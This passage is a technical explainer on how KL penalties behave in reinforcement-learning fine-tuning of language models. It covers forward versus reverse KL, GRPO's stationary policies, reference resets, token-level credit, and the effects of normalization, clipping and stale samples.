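Researchers often call forward KL "mode-covering", meaning that it makes the policy keep everything the reference does, and reverse KL "mode-seeking". If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the forward-KL optimum gives every response at least β/(1 + β) of its reference probability, or 9% at β = 0.1. The reverse-KL optimum guarantees only exp(−1/β), or 0.005% at the same β. Forward KL therefore preserves low-scoring responses that the reference often produces.

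The forward-KL penalty does much less than the reverse-KL penalty to hold back responses that the reference almost never produces. Suppose the better answer in the example has a reference probability of one in a million instead of 10%. At β = 0.1, the reverse-KL optimum gives it 2.2%, and the forward-KL optimum gives it 90%, because the forward-KL coefficient cannot exceed 1. This increase is useful if the rare response is an unusual correct proof and harmful if the response exploits a scoring error. In practice, training can reinforce such a response only after sampling it, which may never happen.

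At the optimum, each penalty multiplies the reference probabilities of equally rewarded responses by the same factor, so a correct solution that is three times as likely as another under the reference stays three times as likely. The exact optimum therefore cannot explain why a trained model loses variety among its correct answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this loss of variety to the expected-reward objective, which the KL penalty only opposes. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links it to reverse KL when the model cannot represent the optimal policy exactly, and suggests minimizing a forward KL from a target that covers only correct responses. A k3 loss instead uses a forward KL from the reference, which also covers incorrect responses.

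In experiments, forward KL keeps more randomness than reverse KL, but results differ on whether this helps. Zhang and Ba trained a model with 3 billion parameters to answer questions with a search engine, computing the KL exactly for the most likely tokens and sampling the rest. Forward KL kept entropy higher for most of training and averaged 42.3% on seven datasets, compared with 36.4% for reverse KL. Reverse KL averaged 42.5% when they added a term that shifts probability from the most likely tokens to the others, which suggests that randomness explained the gap. In a comparison on mathematics, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better, and suggested that forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful. Both studies trained on sequences of tokens, so they test the one-step theory only indirectly.

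### The stationary policies of GRPO

GRPO also changes the reward side of the problem, because group normalization makes each response's advantage depend on the current policy. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, worked out where this leads. They treat each response as one action, ignore clipping and look for stationary policies, which remain optimal when they also serve as the old policy. Since normalized advantages average to zero, their condition simplifies to

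```
π = π_ref / (1 − A/β)
```

where A is the response's expected advantage. This is the forward-KL optimum with the advantage in place of the reward. Because A depends on π, the equation describes a fixed point, and it has an explicit solution only in simple cases.

One such case is a question with two possible answers and groups of two responses. Whenever the rewards in a group differ, normalization gives the better response an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however large the difference. If the better answer has probability p, its expected advantage is 1 − p and the other answer's is −p, so the gap between them is always 1. The example above therefore gives the same results as before, 59% and 91%, even if the better answer earns 100 points instead of 1. When rewards are noisy, the gap shrinks to the chance that the better answer gets the higher reward minus the chance that it gets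 the lower one.

In very large groups, normalization divides the reward gap by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is √(p(1 − p)) in this example. The normalized gap is at least 2 and grows as the policy concentrates on one answer. Vojnovic and Yun describe this as a smaller effective β. They show that the better answer then gets a probability of at least 1/(1 + β²) for any nonzero reference probability, however small. With β = 0.04, which they give as the default in the TRL training library, this lower bound is 99.8%, so the trained policy would mostly reflect the reward.

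They also study two changes to the algorithm. Multiplying k3 by π/π_old restores the reverse-KL gradient, which they call "direct" KL. Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation restores the original reward differences, apart from a factor of 1 − 1/G for groups of G responses. With both changes, GRPO has nearly the same optimum as standard RLHF. Applying their formulas to the example gives these probabilities for the better answer:

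| How the advantage is computed | k3 in the loss, β = 0.5 | k3 in the loss, β = 0.1 | Reverse KL, β = 0.5 | Reverse KL, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of two | 59% | 91% | 45% | 99.96% |
| Large groups, divided by the standard deviation | 84% | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Large groups, mean subtracted only | 59% | 91% | 45% | 99.96% |

With large groups and full normalization, correcting the KL gradient means the policy no longer settles at a balance between maximizing reward and staying close to the reference. As p approaches 1, the normalized reward gap grows like 1/√(1 − p). The reverse-KL penalty grows only like log(1/(1 − p)), too slowly to keep p from reaching 1, while the forward-KL penalty grows like 1/(1 − p), fast enough to do so. A developer who fixes the estimator but keeps the normalization could therefore end up with a less diverse policy than before.

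For a reverse-KL penalty with β above about 0.70, the example has two stationary points, which are at 45% and 97% when β = 1. Vojnovic and Yun call both points maximizers in their main text, but the derivative in their appendix shows that only the lower one attracts the policy. Training that starts from the reference stops at 45%, whereas a policy that starts above 97% continues to 100%.

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied the same combination of reverse KL and full normalization as a series of rounds. Each round finds the exact optimum against a fixed reference, and the result becomes the old policy for the next round. For right-or-wrong rewards, the success rate p follows

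```
log-odds(p_new) = log-odds(p_ref) + 1 / (β·√(p_old·(1 − p_old) + ε))
```

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In the example with β = 1 and a negligible ε, the success rate goes from 10% to 76%, then 53%, then 45%, where it stays. Mroueh proves that a fixed point always exists when ε is positive and that its success rate is higher than the reference's. This does not guarantee that the policy stays diverse. At β = 0.5 with ε = 0.00001, the fixed point is so close to 100% that the difference has no practical meaning.

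### Penalties towards the old policy

A penalty towards the old policy, by contrast, cannot move a stationary point or create a new one, because π_old is updated as π changes. At a fixed point, π equals π_old, so log(π/π_old) and 1 − π_old/π are both zero for every response. The penalty then contributes nothing to the gradient, whether it is in the reward or in the loss, and for either direction of the KL.

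With an exact reverse-KL penalty towards the old policy and no other penalty, each round multiplies the policy's probabilities by exp(r/β) and rescales them. In the example with β = 0.5, the better answer's probability rises from 10% to 45%, 86%, 98% and 99.7% over four rounds. With forward KL, it rises to 59%, 85%, 95% and 98%. Both sequences approach 100% for any β, and β affects only the speed. If several responses tie for the highest reward, they keep their original proportions because each round multiplies them by the same factor.

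The speed can still determine whether real training succeeds. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained models from scratch, without a reference policy, and used a GRPO baseline with a reverse-KL penalty towards the old policy. When the reward was rare and came only at the end, removing this penalty made the error rise instead of fall during training. According to the paper, the penalty keeps the policy close to the samples while several gradient steps reuse them.

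Too much restraint can also hurt performance. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) compared the two directions of KL towards the old policy and found that forward KL gave steadier learning but lower final performance. In the exact analysis, both directions reach the same endpoint, so this difference must come from limited training time or other departures from the theory.

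### Resetting the reference

When the reference is fixed, training slows as it approaches the optimum, because the penalty increasingly cancels the reward gradient. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which studied unusually long training runs, describes this as the KL term coming to dominate the loss. To counter this, it periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy and restarts the optimizer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, calls this method ProRL and reports that without it, standard training on checkable answers stalls after a few hundred steps.

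Resetting the reference to the current policy sets the penalty to zero and starts a new problem with a new optimum. If each stage reaches its optimum before the next reset, the same calculation applies with each new reference, and enough resets take the policy to maximum reward. Developers who want the penalty to keep restraining the policy therefore need to limit the number of resets as well as choose β.

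The earlier rule that k stages equal one stage with β/k holds for reverse KL but fails for a k3 loss. ProRL uses a k3 loss, according to the survey. In the example with β = 0.5, two stages of forward KL bring the probability of the better answer to 85%, while a single stage with β = 0.25 brings it to 78%. Resets therefore loosen a k3 penalty more than they would under the reverse-KL rule.

### A reference that moves continuously

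Zhang and Ba replace the sudden resets with an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's parameters, which they call an EMA anchor:

```
θ_ema ← η·θ_ema + (1 − η)·θ
```

When η is close to 1, the anchor follows the policy slowly, and at η = 1 it is an ordinary fixed reference. To analyze the motion, they approximate the KL near the anchor by a quadratic function of the lag δ = θ − θ_ema. For a step size α, a reward gradient g and a curvature c of the KL in a given direction, the lag changes at each step according to

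```
δ_new = (η − α·β·c)·δ + α·g
```

The lag settles only if the factor multiplying δ lies between −1 and 1. This holds in every direction when α·β·c_max < 1 + η, where c_max is the largest curvature. If α·β·c_max is between η and 1 + η, the lag oscillates as it settles. Above 1 + η, the oscillations grow. A stronger penalty can therefore make training unstable unless the developer also reduces the step size.

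In the stable case, the lag approaches

```
δ = α·g / ((1 − η) + α·β·c)
```

When the reward gradient is zero, the lag and the penalty are also zero, so the anchor leaves the stationary points of the reward objective unchanged, as a penalty towards the old policy does. While the reward gradient persists, substituting the lag into the update shows that the policy keeps moving at (1 − η)/((1 − η) + α·β·c) times its unpenalized speed. With η = 0.99 and α·β·c = 0.01, it moves at half speed. At η = 1 the speed is zero, and the policy stops at a fixed distance from the reference.

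The analysis assumes plain gradient steps and slowly changing gradients and curvature, but the experiments used the Adam optimizer and updated the anchor only every ten steps. In those experiments, replacing GRPO's fixed reference with an EMA anchor raised the average score on the search tasks from 31.2% to 34.8%. It also raised the chance that at least one of 16 attempts at a mathematics problem succeeded. With a moving anchor, the policy can eventually concentrate completely on the highest reward, but Zhang and Ba saw no loss of coverage during these runs.

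## Which tokens are held responsible for drift?

When the penalty is in the reward, each token is penalized for its own departure from the reference policy and for every later departure, whereas a per-token penalty in the loss applies only to the token's own departure. Earlier, k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss gave the same gradient because there was only a single action, with no later departures to count. In a multi-token response, they give different gradients and can lead to different policies.

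### The gradient for a sequence

Let d_t be the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) for token t, given the prompt and the tokens before it, and let s_t be the score function for that token. The log-ratio and the score function of a whole response are sums over its tokens, so the one-action result becomes

```
KL(π‖π_ref)  = E[d_1 + … + d_T]
∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E[(d_1 + … + d_T)·(s_1 + … + s_T)]
```

Multiplying out the brackets gives one product d_j·s_t for every pair of tokens. If token j comes before token t, d_j is already fixed when the policy draws token t. The score function s_t averages to zero over that draw, so the product does too.

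This argument fails when token j comes after token t. The choice of token t changes the text that the policy continues from, and so changes how far later tokens are likely to depart from the reference. The average of d_j then differs between one choice of token t and another, and the product doesn't cancel. Only the past terms drop out, which leaves

```
full gradient:   E[Σ s_t·(d_t + d_{t+1} + … + d_T)]
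local gradient:  E[Σ s_t·d_t]
```

The bracketed term in the first line is the return-to-go of the log-ratios. A per-token k2 loss produces the second line. A per-token k3 loss, as in GRPO, is also local, but it replaces d_t with 1 − π_ref/π.

Much of the work on this difference concerns on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes responses and training pulls its token probabilities towards those of a teacher model. The teacher replaces the reference policy, and the divergence is usually the whole training signal instead of a penalty alongside a reward. *GR-OPD* (2026), which credits the earlier paper *MiniLLM* with the return-to-go derivation, writes the sequence KL as a sum over all possible prefixes. Each term is the prefix's probability times the divergence between the student's and teacher's next-token distributions there. The local gradient accounts for changes in those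 divergences but omits changes in how often the student reaches each prefix.

The future terms disappear because the code squares each token's log-ratio separately, not simply because the penalty is in the loss. Squaring the total instead, with a loss of ½·(d_1 + … + d_T)², gives the full gradient, because the derivative is the sum of the log-ratios times the sum of the score functions. Conversely, a penalty computed as a fixed number becomes local if the code credits each token only with its immediate penalty.

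### A two-token example

Suppose the policy and the reference both split evenly between A and B at the first token. After A, the policy still matches the reference. After B, training has made the policy almost certain to write a token that the reference chooses about 14% of the time, so the second token's expected log-ratio after B is about 2.

At the first token, the log-ratio is zero for both choices, so a local loss has zero gradient there, whether it uses k2 or k3. It acts only on the second token, where it pushes directly against the drift.

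With the return-to-go, choosing A carries an expected penalty of 0 and choosing B one of 2. The score function is again +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, so the first token's contribution to the gradient is

```
local:         0.5·(0)(0.5) + 0.5·(0)(−0.5) =  0
return-to-go:  0.5·(0)(0.5) + 0.5·(2)(−0.5) = −0.5
```

The negative gradient makes A more likely, so the policy learns to avoid B because of what B leads to.

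Without a task reward, both penalties would eventually return the policy to the reference, since the local loss would remove the drift after B. The two penalties have lastingly different effects when a reward favors the drift. Suppose that after B the reference assigns X a probability of 10% and Y a probability of 90%, and that the response BX receives a reward of 1 while all others receive 0. With β = 0.5, the probability of X after B settles at 45% under either penalty, as in the earlier one-step example.

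Choosing B then brings an expected reward of 0.45 and an expected second-token penalty of 0.20. B ends up with a probability of 71% under the local loss, which leaves out that penalty when adjusting the first token, and 62% under the return-to-go, which includes it. The reward-tilted reference also gives B a probability of 62%. For sequences, then, a per-token k2 loss no longer has the same optimum as k1 in the reward.

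The full gradient averages to zero at the optimum, which is the reward-tilted reference. There, the reward minus β times the total log-ratio is the same for every response, so the reward minus β times the return-to-go from token t depends only on the tokens before t. It therefore acts as a baseline and contributes nothing to the gradient on average. With a local weight, the average contribution need not be zero. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves a related result for a student that learns from several teachers. At the optimum, the probability of each token depends on its own score and on a value summed over all its possible continuations, so matching the teachers one token at a time is not enough.

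### Other token-wise divergences

The future terms are not peculiar to k1. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* proves a theorem for penalties of the form f(u_1) + … + f(u_T), where u_t is the ratio π_ref/π for token t and f is a differentiable convex function. In the exact gradient, β multiplies this weight on token t's score function:

```
f(u_t) + f(u_{t+1}) + … + f(u_T)  −  f′(u_t)·u_t
```

The sum is the sampling part from the earlier product rule, and the last term is the estimate part. A per-token loss supplies only the last term and omits the future terms, which matter whenever the choice of a token affects later penalties.

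For k1, f(u) is −log u. The last term equals the constant 1, which averages out, and the sum is the return-to-go derived above. For k3, f(u) is u − 1 − log u, and the weight simplifies to the token's own log-ratio plus the k3 values of all later tokens. Since k1 and k3 have the same average, the expected gradient is again that of the reverse KL. Measuring later drift with k3, which is never negative, therefore does not bias the gradient. The problem with putting k3 in the reward comes from the token's own term, which must be able to take negative as well as positive values.

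In a finite batch, however, the k3 values of later tokens add up to a penalty on every token, and the unavoidable part of that penalty only adds noise. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* tried to remove this part by subtracting a baseline equal to the average divergence per token times the number of tokens left. This did not improve results, which the paper attributes to the baseline being too coarse. The method uses k1 by default.

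### How PPO passes the penalty back

PPO, as set up in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), follows the arrangement described earlier, with a penalty of β·d_t on every token and the reward model's score on the last. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) combines the value function's predictions, V, with the observed rewards:

```
δ_t = r_t + γ·V(after token t) − V(before token t)
A_t = δ_t + (γλ)·δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²·δ_{t+2} + …
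```

Here r_t is the token's reward, and δ_t measures how much better the result at token t was than the value function predicted. The parameter λ controls how much the estimate relies on observed rewards rather than predictions, and the discount γ reduces the weight of later rewards. If both equal 1, all the predictions cancel except the first, and A_t is the return-to-go minus that prediction, which serves as a baseline.

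In the two-token example without a task reward, an accurate value function predicts −β at the start, 0 after A and −2β after B. For any λ, the first token's advantage then averages +β if the policy chose A and −β if it chose B. The value function thus attributes the later penalty to the choice that caused it, and also serves as a baseline.

λ matters when the value function is inaccurate. If the value function predicted zero everywhere, λ = 0 would give the first token no penalty for later drift, just as a local loss does. With λ = 0.95, which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes as a common default, an observed penalty loses half its weight after about 14 tokens and more than 99% after 100. In a long response, early tokens are therefore held responsible for distant drift mostly through the value function's predictions.

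Discounting changes the target of the estimate, so even a perfect value function predicts only discounted penalties when γ is below 1. At γ = 0.99, drift 100 tokens later counts for 37% of its size, and drift 500 tokens later counts for 0.7%. At γ = 0, each token's estimate includes only its own penalty. PPO normally applies the same γ to the task reward, so discounting the penalty also reduces the credit early tokens receive for a good final score.

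The cumulative penalty also affects when the policy stops writing. Suppose β is 0.05 and the policy's tokens have an average log-ratio of 0.01. Continuing for another 1,000 tokens adds a penalty of 0.5, half the reward for a correct answer if that reward is 1. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that PPO's penalty may implicitly discourage long responses for this reason. A local loss compares only the policy's and the reference model's probabilities of stopping at that point, so it does not account for the divergence that further text would add.

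### One number at the end

A method without a value function can add up the log-ratios and subtract the total from the response's reward, so every token receives the same penalty. For example, if the log-ratios of a four-token response are 1, 0, 2 and −1, each token receives a penalty of 2.

| Penalty | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Return-to-go | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
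| One total for the response | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The last token is less likely under the policy than under the reference, so the local and cumulative penalties both raise its probability. The single total lowers its probability because it penalizes the token for earlier drift.

This blame cancels over many samples because the total adds only past terms, which average to zero. The expected gradient is therefore still exact, as long as nothing else alters the penalty. But using a single number loses information within each sample, which adds noise. Tang and Munos point out that dropping the past terms removes almost half of the products in the estimate.

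A single total has the practical advantage that its baseline is easy to compute. Tang and Munos use the average total log-ratio of the other responses in the batch. They find it hard to construct a useful baseline for each token's return-to-go, since the responses no longer share a prefix by then. PPO's value function provides a baseline for each token, but it requires another network.

### Noise grows with length

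The future terms make the gradient correct but noisier. In *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) bound the variance by assuming that no log-ratio or score function exceeds a fixed size. For a response of T tokens, the local estimate sums T products, so its worst-case variance grows as T². The sequence-level estimate sums about T² products, so its worst-case variance grows as T⁴.

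Typical growth is slower. If all the log-ratios and score functions were independent, with mean zero and variance 1, the variance of each estimate would equal the number of products of a log-ratio and a score function that it sums. For 1,000 tokens, that is 1,000 for the local estimate, about 500,000 for the return-to-go and 1,000,000 for a single total. The return-to-go's standard deviation would be about 22 times the local estimate's. Once the policy has drifted, the log-ratios also average above zero, so each return-to-go contains a predictable part proportional to the number of tokens left. Without a baseline, the variance from this part grows with the cube of the total number of tokens.

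Fu and colleagues illustrated the effect with a small network that learned to move a point along a line. In one task the point had to go from +2 to −3, and in the other from −2 to +3. They trained a teacher for each task, distilled both into one student, and varied the discount on future log-ratios from 0 to 1, with three random seeds. Higher values generally gave noisier gradients, in several runs by a factor of ten or more. The student moved towards both targets when the discount was 0, but often drifted off course and settled elsewhere when it was 1, even though the expected gradient is correct at that setting.

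### Is the missing future term an error?

Tang and Munos argue that a developer who wants to penalize the sequence KL should use its gradient, and that a per-token loss supplies at best part of that gradient. They tested this by distilling a language model with 70 billion parameters into one with 8 billion. The local k2-type gradient reduced the sequence KL, while k3 applied to each token made little progress. The sequence-level gradient reduced it faster than either, and faster still with a baseline or with the past terms removed. Because the sequence KL was both the goal and the measure of success, the experiment shows that the full gradient minimizes this divergence better in practice, despite the noise, but not that the resulting model is more useful.

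*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* also treats the local loss as incomplete and corrects GRPO without adding a value function. The method computes the usual group-normalized advantage from the task reward alone, then subtracts β times each token's return-to-go. The log-ratios are already available from sampling, so the only added computation is one cumulative sum. In the paper's tests, only the largest of three models clearly did better with this method than with a penalty in the loss.

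Zhang and Ba accept the derivation but argue that when reasoning traces are long and rewards are reliable, the sequence-level penalty does not help and developers should use a token-level one. The two-token example suggests a reason. If B begins an unusual but correct proof, the reference may assign low probability to every later step, and the return-to-go counts all of those penalties against B. A token-level penalty restrains each step only in its own context, so whether B was worthwhile depends on the reward. This is attractive when a program checks the proof. It is riskier when the reward comes from a learned model that may be wrong about unfamiliar text, because the penalty is then meant to discourage tokens that lead to such text.

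The paper's experimental evidence is weaker than its argument. The paper compares its method with WARP, an earlier method that uses a sequence-level penalty and a moving-average reference. WARP scored far below ordinary GRPO on the paper's search tasks, but it is a separate method, so the gap can't be attributed to the future terms alone.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reaches a similar practical conclusion. It sets the discount to zero because higher values did not improve performance, though it acknowledges that a higher value is more mathematically correct. In one example, a student model treats a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The largest log-ratios fall on the tokens that begin the mistaken lines of reasoning. The wrong final answer receives almost no penalty because it is predictable from the preceding text.

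A local penalty works well here because the teacher assigns low probability to a wrong token at the point where the student picks it. In the two-token example, B is as likely as A under the reference, and the problem appears only afterwards. How much the future terms add therefore depends on how often drift begins with a token that is likely under the reference.

They also help only if the later log-ratios are informative. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) identifies this as a second risk alongside variance. Fu and colleagues show a student stuck in a loop of repeated text, where the teacher also gives the repeated tokens high probability. The log-ratios inside the loop are then small, so summing them adds little to the penalty on the token that started it. The same could happen with a reference policy, which is also a language model predicting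 each token from the preceding ones.

Direct comparisons have given conflicting results. In *β-OPSD*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) held the target and training set-up fixed and changed only the credit each token received. Return-to-go with a discount of 0.99 did better than local weights on all three mathematics benchmarks. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) combined future log-ratios with GAE and tried four discounts from 0.99 to 0.9999, but none improved on the local penalty. At 0.995 and 0.999, the student's entropy collapsed and its performance fell sharply. The paper suggests that noise from hundreds of later tokens overwhelmed the signal.

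The choice of target may explain part of the disagreement. Xu and colleagues used an even mixture of the teacher and the current student as the target, which roughly halves the log-ratios and so leaves less noise to accumulate. No experiment has varied the target and the discount together to test this.

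## What do normalization, clipping and stale samples do to the penalty?

The equivalences derived so far assume fresh samples and a penalty that enters the update unchanged. Training code usually breaks both assumptions because it normalizes rewards, clips updates and reuses samples from an older policy. Each of these steps affects a penalty in the reward differently from a penalty in the loss, so two placements that are equivalent in theory can differ greatly in strength or lead to different policies.

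### Normalization rescales only the reward-side penalty

Group normalization divides each reward, including any penalty in it, by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO adds its penalty to the loss after this division, so the penalty is not rescaled.

Let p be the pass rate, the probability that the policy answers a prompt correctly, and let K be the reverse KL. Suppose that rewards are 0 or 1, groups are large, and each placement uses a formula with the exact reverse-KL gradient. The expected updates are then

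```
penalty in the reward:  (∇p − β·∇K) / σ̃
penalty in the loss:     ∇p/σ − β·∇K
```

Here σ = √(p(1 − p)) is the standard deviation of the task rewards, and σ̃ is the standard deviation after subtracting the penalties. When the penalties are small, the two are nearly equal, which gives these weights:

| Pass rate | Weight on ∇p | Weight on ∇K, penalty in the reward | Weight on ∇K, penalty in the loss |
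|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2β | β |
| 90% | 3.3 | 3.3β | β |
| 99% | 10 | 10β | β |

A penalty in the reward has the same weight relative to the reward, β, for every prompt, but the effective coefficient of a penalty in the loss depends on the prompt's pass rate p. It is β·√(p(1 − p)), which is half of β when p is 50% and about a tenth of β when p is 99%. Vojnovic and Yun describe this shrinking effective β.

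The difference changes where training ends. In the earlier example, with a reference probability of 10% and β = 0.5, training with large groups and a reverse-KL penalty in the loss raised the better answer's probability to 100%. With the penalty in the reward, the update balances at 45%, where ∇p = β·∇K. This is the better answer's probability under the reward-tilted reference.

However, normalization makes it hard for the policy to settle at the reward-tilted reference. The reward minus the penalty is the same for every answer there, so σ̃ is zero. Near that point, σ̃ shrinks as fast as the differences it divides, so the update keeps its full size. With two answers, the gradient has size √(p(1 − p)) on both sides of the optimum and changes sign there, so fixed-size steps carry the policy back and forth across it. This derivation is new and unpublished. The small constant that most code adds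 to the denominator damps the movement only very close to the optimum.

### The arcsine objective

On 0/1 rewards, normalization also changes what GRPO maximizes. The average of r·∇log π is ∇p, and subtracting the constant p from the reward changes nothing on average. The expected update for one prompt is therefore

```
E[(r − p)/√(p(1 − p)) · ∇log π] = ∇p / √(p(1 − p))
                                = ∇[2·arcsin(√p)]
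```

The last step holds because the derivative of 2·arcsin(√p) with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). So GRPO maximizes 2·arcsin(√p) for each prompt instead of the pass rate. Raising a pass rate from 50% to 60% adds 0.20 to this quantity, and raising it from 89% to 99% adds 0.48.

*Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) credits the arcsine objective to a 2025 paper by Davis and Recht and extends it to groups of G answers. The result holds except at pass rates near 0 or 1, where many groups contain only right or only wrong answers and so have no reward differences to learn from. At a pass rate of p, the probability of such a group is p^G + (1 − p)^G. At a pass rate of 90%, that is 66% for groups of four and 43% for groups of eight.

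### Can the penalty be folded into the reward?

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* argues that the arcsine objective rules out a penalty in the reward. The paper takes 2·arcsin(√p) − β·K as the goal. A penalty added after normalization gives the gradient of this goal, provided that its own gradient is exact. A penalty subtracted before normalization differs in two ways. Its gradient picks up the factor 1/σ̃, which varies between prompts and over training. The factor itself also depends on the penalty:

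```
σ̃² = p(1 − p) − 2β·Cov(r, D) + β²·Var(D)
```

D is the total log-ratio of a response. Changing β changes the weight on both the reward and the penalty. If the objective were linear in p, the factor would be constant and the developer could fold the penalty into the reward. Because the arcsine function is curved, no choice of β makes the penalty in the reward and the penalty in the loss agree across prompts.

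Liu and colleagues give the opposite advice for a penalty in the reward. They combine it with the task reward before any normalization, because rescaling only one of them would distort the trade-off that β sets. The two papers start from different goals. Combining first preserves the intended balance on each prompt if the goal is E[r] − β·KL, but the penalty has to be added after normalization if the goal is the arcsine objective minus a penalty. There is no mathematical reason to prefer either goal, and the arcsine function is a by-product of dividing by the standard deviation. Groups whose rewards are all equal give a stronger, practical reason not to combine first.

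### Four correct answers

Suppose a group has four correct answers, each with a reward of 1, and penalties of 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004 (already multiplied by β). The mean of the penalized rewards is 0.9975 and their standard deviation is 0.00112.

| Penalty | Reward minus penalty | Difference from the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.0015 | 1.34 |
| 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.0005 | 0.45 |
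| 0.003 | 0.997 | −0.0005 | −0.45 |
| 0.004 | 0.996 | −0.0015 | −1.34 |

Without the penalties, all four advantages would be zero and the group would give no update. The penalties give the last answer an advantage of −1.34 even though it is correct. A wrong answer gets only −1 in a group with two right answers, two wrong answers and no penalty.

The size of the penalties hardly affects the advantages. Halving β halves both the differences and the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same until the differences become as small as the constant in the denominator. In a group of two, normalization keeps only the sign of the difference, so the answer closer to the reference gets +1 and the other gets −1. Some code divides by n − 1 instead of n when computing the standard deviation, as *SPPO* (2026) does in its analysis of GRPO. This shrinks the four advantages slightly, to ±1.16 and ±0.39.

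If the fourth answer were wrong, the standard deviation would be 0.434, and the penalties would shift the advantages by only a few thousandths. Changing that one answer from wrong to right makes the penalty nearly 400 times as strong. In a group of four wrong answers, the one closest to the reference gets an advantage of +1.34, as if it were right. Groups with all answers right or all wrong become more common as pass rates approach 0 or 1, so the penalty may dominate many of the updates late in training.

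A loss-side penalty keeps its strength of β in all these groups. It disappears only if the code drops groups with equal rewards from the batch, as some GRPO variants do to save computation.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* also considers normalizing the penalized reward separately at each token position. In small groups, the resulting means and standard deviations are noisy, especially at late positions, which only the longest responses reach. The paper therefore adds the penalty after normalization. It attributes the collapse of its own reward-side runs, covered in the next section, to the distorted objective.

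### Methods that do not divide by the standard deviation

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts the average of the other rewards in the group from each reward. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, subtracts the mean of the whole group. Neither divides by the standard deviation, so a small penalty has only a small effect on the advantages. In the four-answer example, the largest advantage is 0.0020 under RLOO and 0.0015 under Dr. GRPO.

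Both methods have an objective that is linear in the pass rate, so a developer can fold the penalty into the reward. In Dr. GRPO, the two placements still differ slightly, because subtracting the full group mean multiplies the expected reward gradient by the factor 1 − 1/G noted earlier. This shrinks a penalty in the reward but not one in the loss, so in groups of four the loss penalty's effective β is a third larger. RLOO avoids this by leaving an answer's own reward out of the average.

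Omitting the division reduces the relative weight of hard prompts. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) shows that on 0/1 rewards, RLOO and GRPO push in the same direction, from wrong answers towards right ones, and differ only in how much they weight each prompt. The weight is p̂(1 − p̂) for RLOO and √(p̂(1 − p̂)) for GRPO, where p̂ is the share of correct answers in the group. A prompt with 1% correct answers therefore counts 4% as much as one with 50% under RLOO, and 20% as much under GRPO.

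Normalizing over the whole batch is a compromise. Liu and colleagues list PPO and REINFORCE++ among the methods that do this. Every prompt then shares one standard deviation, so the balance between reward and penalty is the same for every prompt. That standard deviation comes mostly from differences in task reward. If it were 0.4, the advantages of the four correct answers would differ by less than 0.01.

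### Clipping can switch off a reward-side penalty

PPO and GRPO weight each token's advantage A by the importance ratio w = π/π_old, and then clip it:

```
min(w·A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)
```

If A is positive and w exceeds 1 + ε, this expression is constant and the token's gradient is zero. A penalty in the reward is part of A, so clipping removes its gradient along with the task reward's.

Suppose a token has a task advantage of 1 and a reward-side penalty of 0.2, for a net advantage of 0.8. If ε = 0.2 and the token's probability has risen by 30%, clipping stops the update, so the penalty cannot pull the probability back during the remaining steps on that batch. It could do so only if it were larger than the task advantage, because the net advantage would then be negative and the clip would not block a decrease in probability. GRPO's loss-side penalty is outside the clip, so it keeps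 pulling the probability back after the reward term has stopped.

### Stale samples change the gradient

Samples become stale when the policy changes after generating them. In the experiments of *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, the model answered 256 prompts at once and was then updated four times, on 64 prompts each time, so only the first update used fresh samples. Even that update was slightly off-policy, because the software that generates text computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model.

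The ratio w corrects for this mismatch. It automatically applies to a reward-side penalty, because that penalty is part of the advantage, which w multiplies. GRPO's k3 term lacks this correction.

Suppose the reference policy chooses answers A and B equally often. The old policy chose A 80% of the time, and after a few steps the current policy chooses it 90% of the time. The table gives the expected gradient of each penalty, ignoring clipping. A positive gradient moves the policy back towards the reference.

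| Penalty | Fresh samples | Samples from the old policy |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward, recomputed at every step | 0.198 | 0.198 |
| k1 in the reward, stored with the batch | 0.198 | 0.125 |
| k2 in the loss, without the ratio | 0.198 | 0.337 |
| k3 in the loss, without the ratio | 0.400 | 0.756 |
| k1 in the loss, without the ratio | 0 | −0.100 |

The loss-side k2 and k3 penalties pull too hard because the old policy produced B twice as often as the current policy would, and B has the larger coefficient. The k1 term in the loss is useless with fresh samples because the score function averages to zero. With stale samples that average is no longer zero, and the term becomes harmful because it pushes the current policy away from the old one and, in this example, away from the reference too.

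PPO computes rewards before the updates begin, so its penalty measures the distance from π_old to π_ref, as Zang points out in an online note comparing PPO with GRPO. The penalty's gradient is that of KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π‖π_old), which omits any drift since sampling. The resulting error is zero at the first step on each batch, and recomputing the log-ratio at every step removes it.

Zang concludes that off-policy training cannot simply move this penalty into the loss, and would need to compute the KL over the whole vocabulary at each token. That calculation removes the dependence on which token the old policy sampled, but the importance ratio does the same on average with much less computation.

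### Two corrections with different results

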